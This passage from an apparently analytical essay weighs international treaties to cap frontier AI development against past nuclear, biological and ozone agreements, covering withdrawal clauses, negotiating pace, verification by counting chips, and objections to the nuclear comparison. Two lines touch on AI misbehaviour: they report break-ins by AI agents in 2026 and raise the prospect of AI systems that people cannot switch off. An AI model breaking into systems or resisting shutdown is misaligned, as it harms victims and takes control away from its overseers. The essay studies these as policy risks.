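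Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of a limit. Governments would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might leak secrets. They concede that the political will does not yet exist, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would make these drawbacks worth accepting. If leaders believed that, the drawbacks would look small to them, much as the cost of cutting CFCs did once the cancers had been counted. Leaders do not believe it at present, and evidence is more likely than signatures to persuade them. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 helped, but officials can still blame those on poor security.

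A way out of the agreement might also make it easier for states to accept. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight earlier agreements, including the missile, biological and ozone treaties, and finds that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. Most set out how a state could withdraw instead. Finke proposes a cap for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Finke admits that companies might spend the fixed period preparing to race when it ended. He also considers letting a council of experts decide, which would give scientists more formal power than they had in any of the nine cases, but he expects governments to resist this as a loss of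 sovereignty.

### Eight years is a long time

Each of the arms and ozone treaties came at least eight years after the first statement. At that pace, a treaty following the open letters of 2023 would arrive in 2031 at the earliest. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will automate its own research ranged from 2028 to 2033. If the earlier estimates are right, such a treaty would come too late to govern that step.

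The historical pace understates how quickly governments can reach an agreement, because they spent most of those years not negotiating. Once leaders wanted an agreement, the talks in Moscow took ten days in 1963, the formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol took nine months, and the two navies needed eighteen days of meetings. In each case the negotiators already had either a draft or an understanding of how to check compliance. For AI, the comparable preparation would be for both governments to test methods of monitoring chips before they need them.

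Delay may also weaken scientists' influence. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) noted that AI researchers could shape a debate whose terms were still open, and predicted that this advantage would shrink as the terms became fixed. In 2026 both governments have settled views about AI and national power, which scientists have to argue against.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Much of this reasoning rests on arms control between the nuclear superpowers, and many scholars doubt that it applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear arms control. Critics mainly argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon; that software is harder to detect than uranium; that private companies develop AI, whereas governments built the bomb; that AI changes faster than institutions can; and that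 no event has produced agreement about AI's risks as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals thinkable, and shows what is unlikely to work. For example, the many arguments against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, have led researchers to consider controlling chips instead. Fujimoto and Benz keep the nuclear comparison because no other field has so long a record of hostile superpowers agreeing on ways to check each other. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) still recommends the IAEA's mix of inspections and technical help as a guide to compliance.

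Vaynman and Volpe (2023) make a more precise objection in *Dual Use Deception*, which examines 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are isolated, so a country can admit inspectors without exposing much else. Warships are part of a large industry, but rivals can recognise them from a distance. When a technology is both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated, more inspection is necessary and each inspection reveals more. States have almost never reached agreements on technologies in this "dead zone", where Vaynman and Volpe place AI.

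Counting chips answers half of the objection, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain and inspectors could find them without reading anyone's software. The other half remains, because the chips would still be in data centres that serve banks, hospitals and armies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit behaviour instead of capabilities, as the US and Soviet navies did in 1972, and accept that they will discover violations only after the damage. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it is a poor way to deal with a system that people cannot switch off.

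The non-nuclear cases help answer some of the other objections. Private companies made CFCs, and a biological weapons programme can begin with a single vial, which is about as easy to hide as software. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the Montreal Protocol as a model and attributes the treaty's success to scientific consensus, substitutes and help for poorer countries, but warns that AI moves faster and involves more actors. Scientists reached consensus on the cause of the ozone damage only after the protocol was signed, which is a mildly encouraging sign that governments might act on AI before they have proof.

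The failure of the Baruch Plan is especially relevant to a cap on AI training. In that 1946 proposal, the United States offered to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Finke puts the American lead in AI at about seven months. Beijing could raise the same objection to a cap that froze that lead, while Washington would refuse one that erased it.
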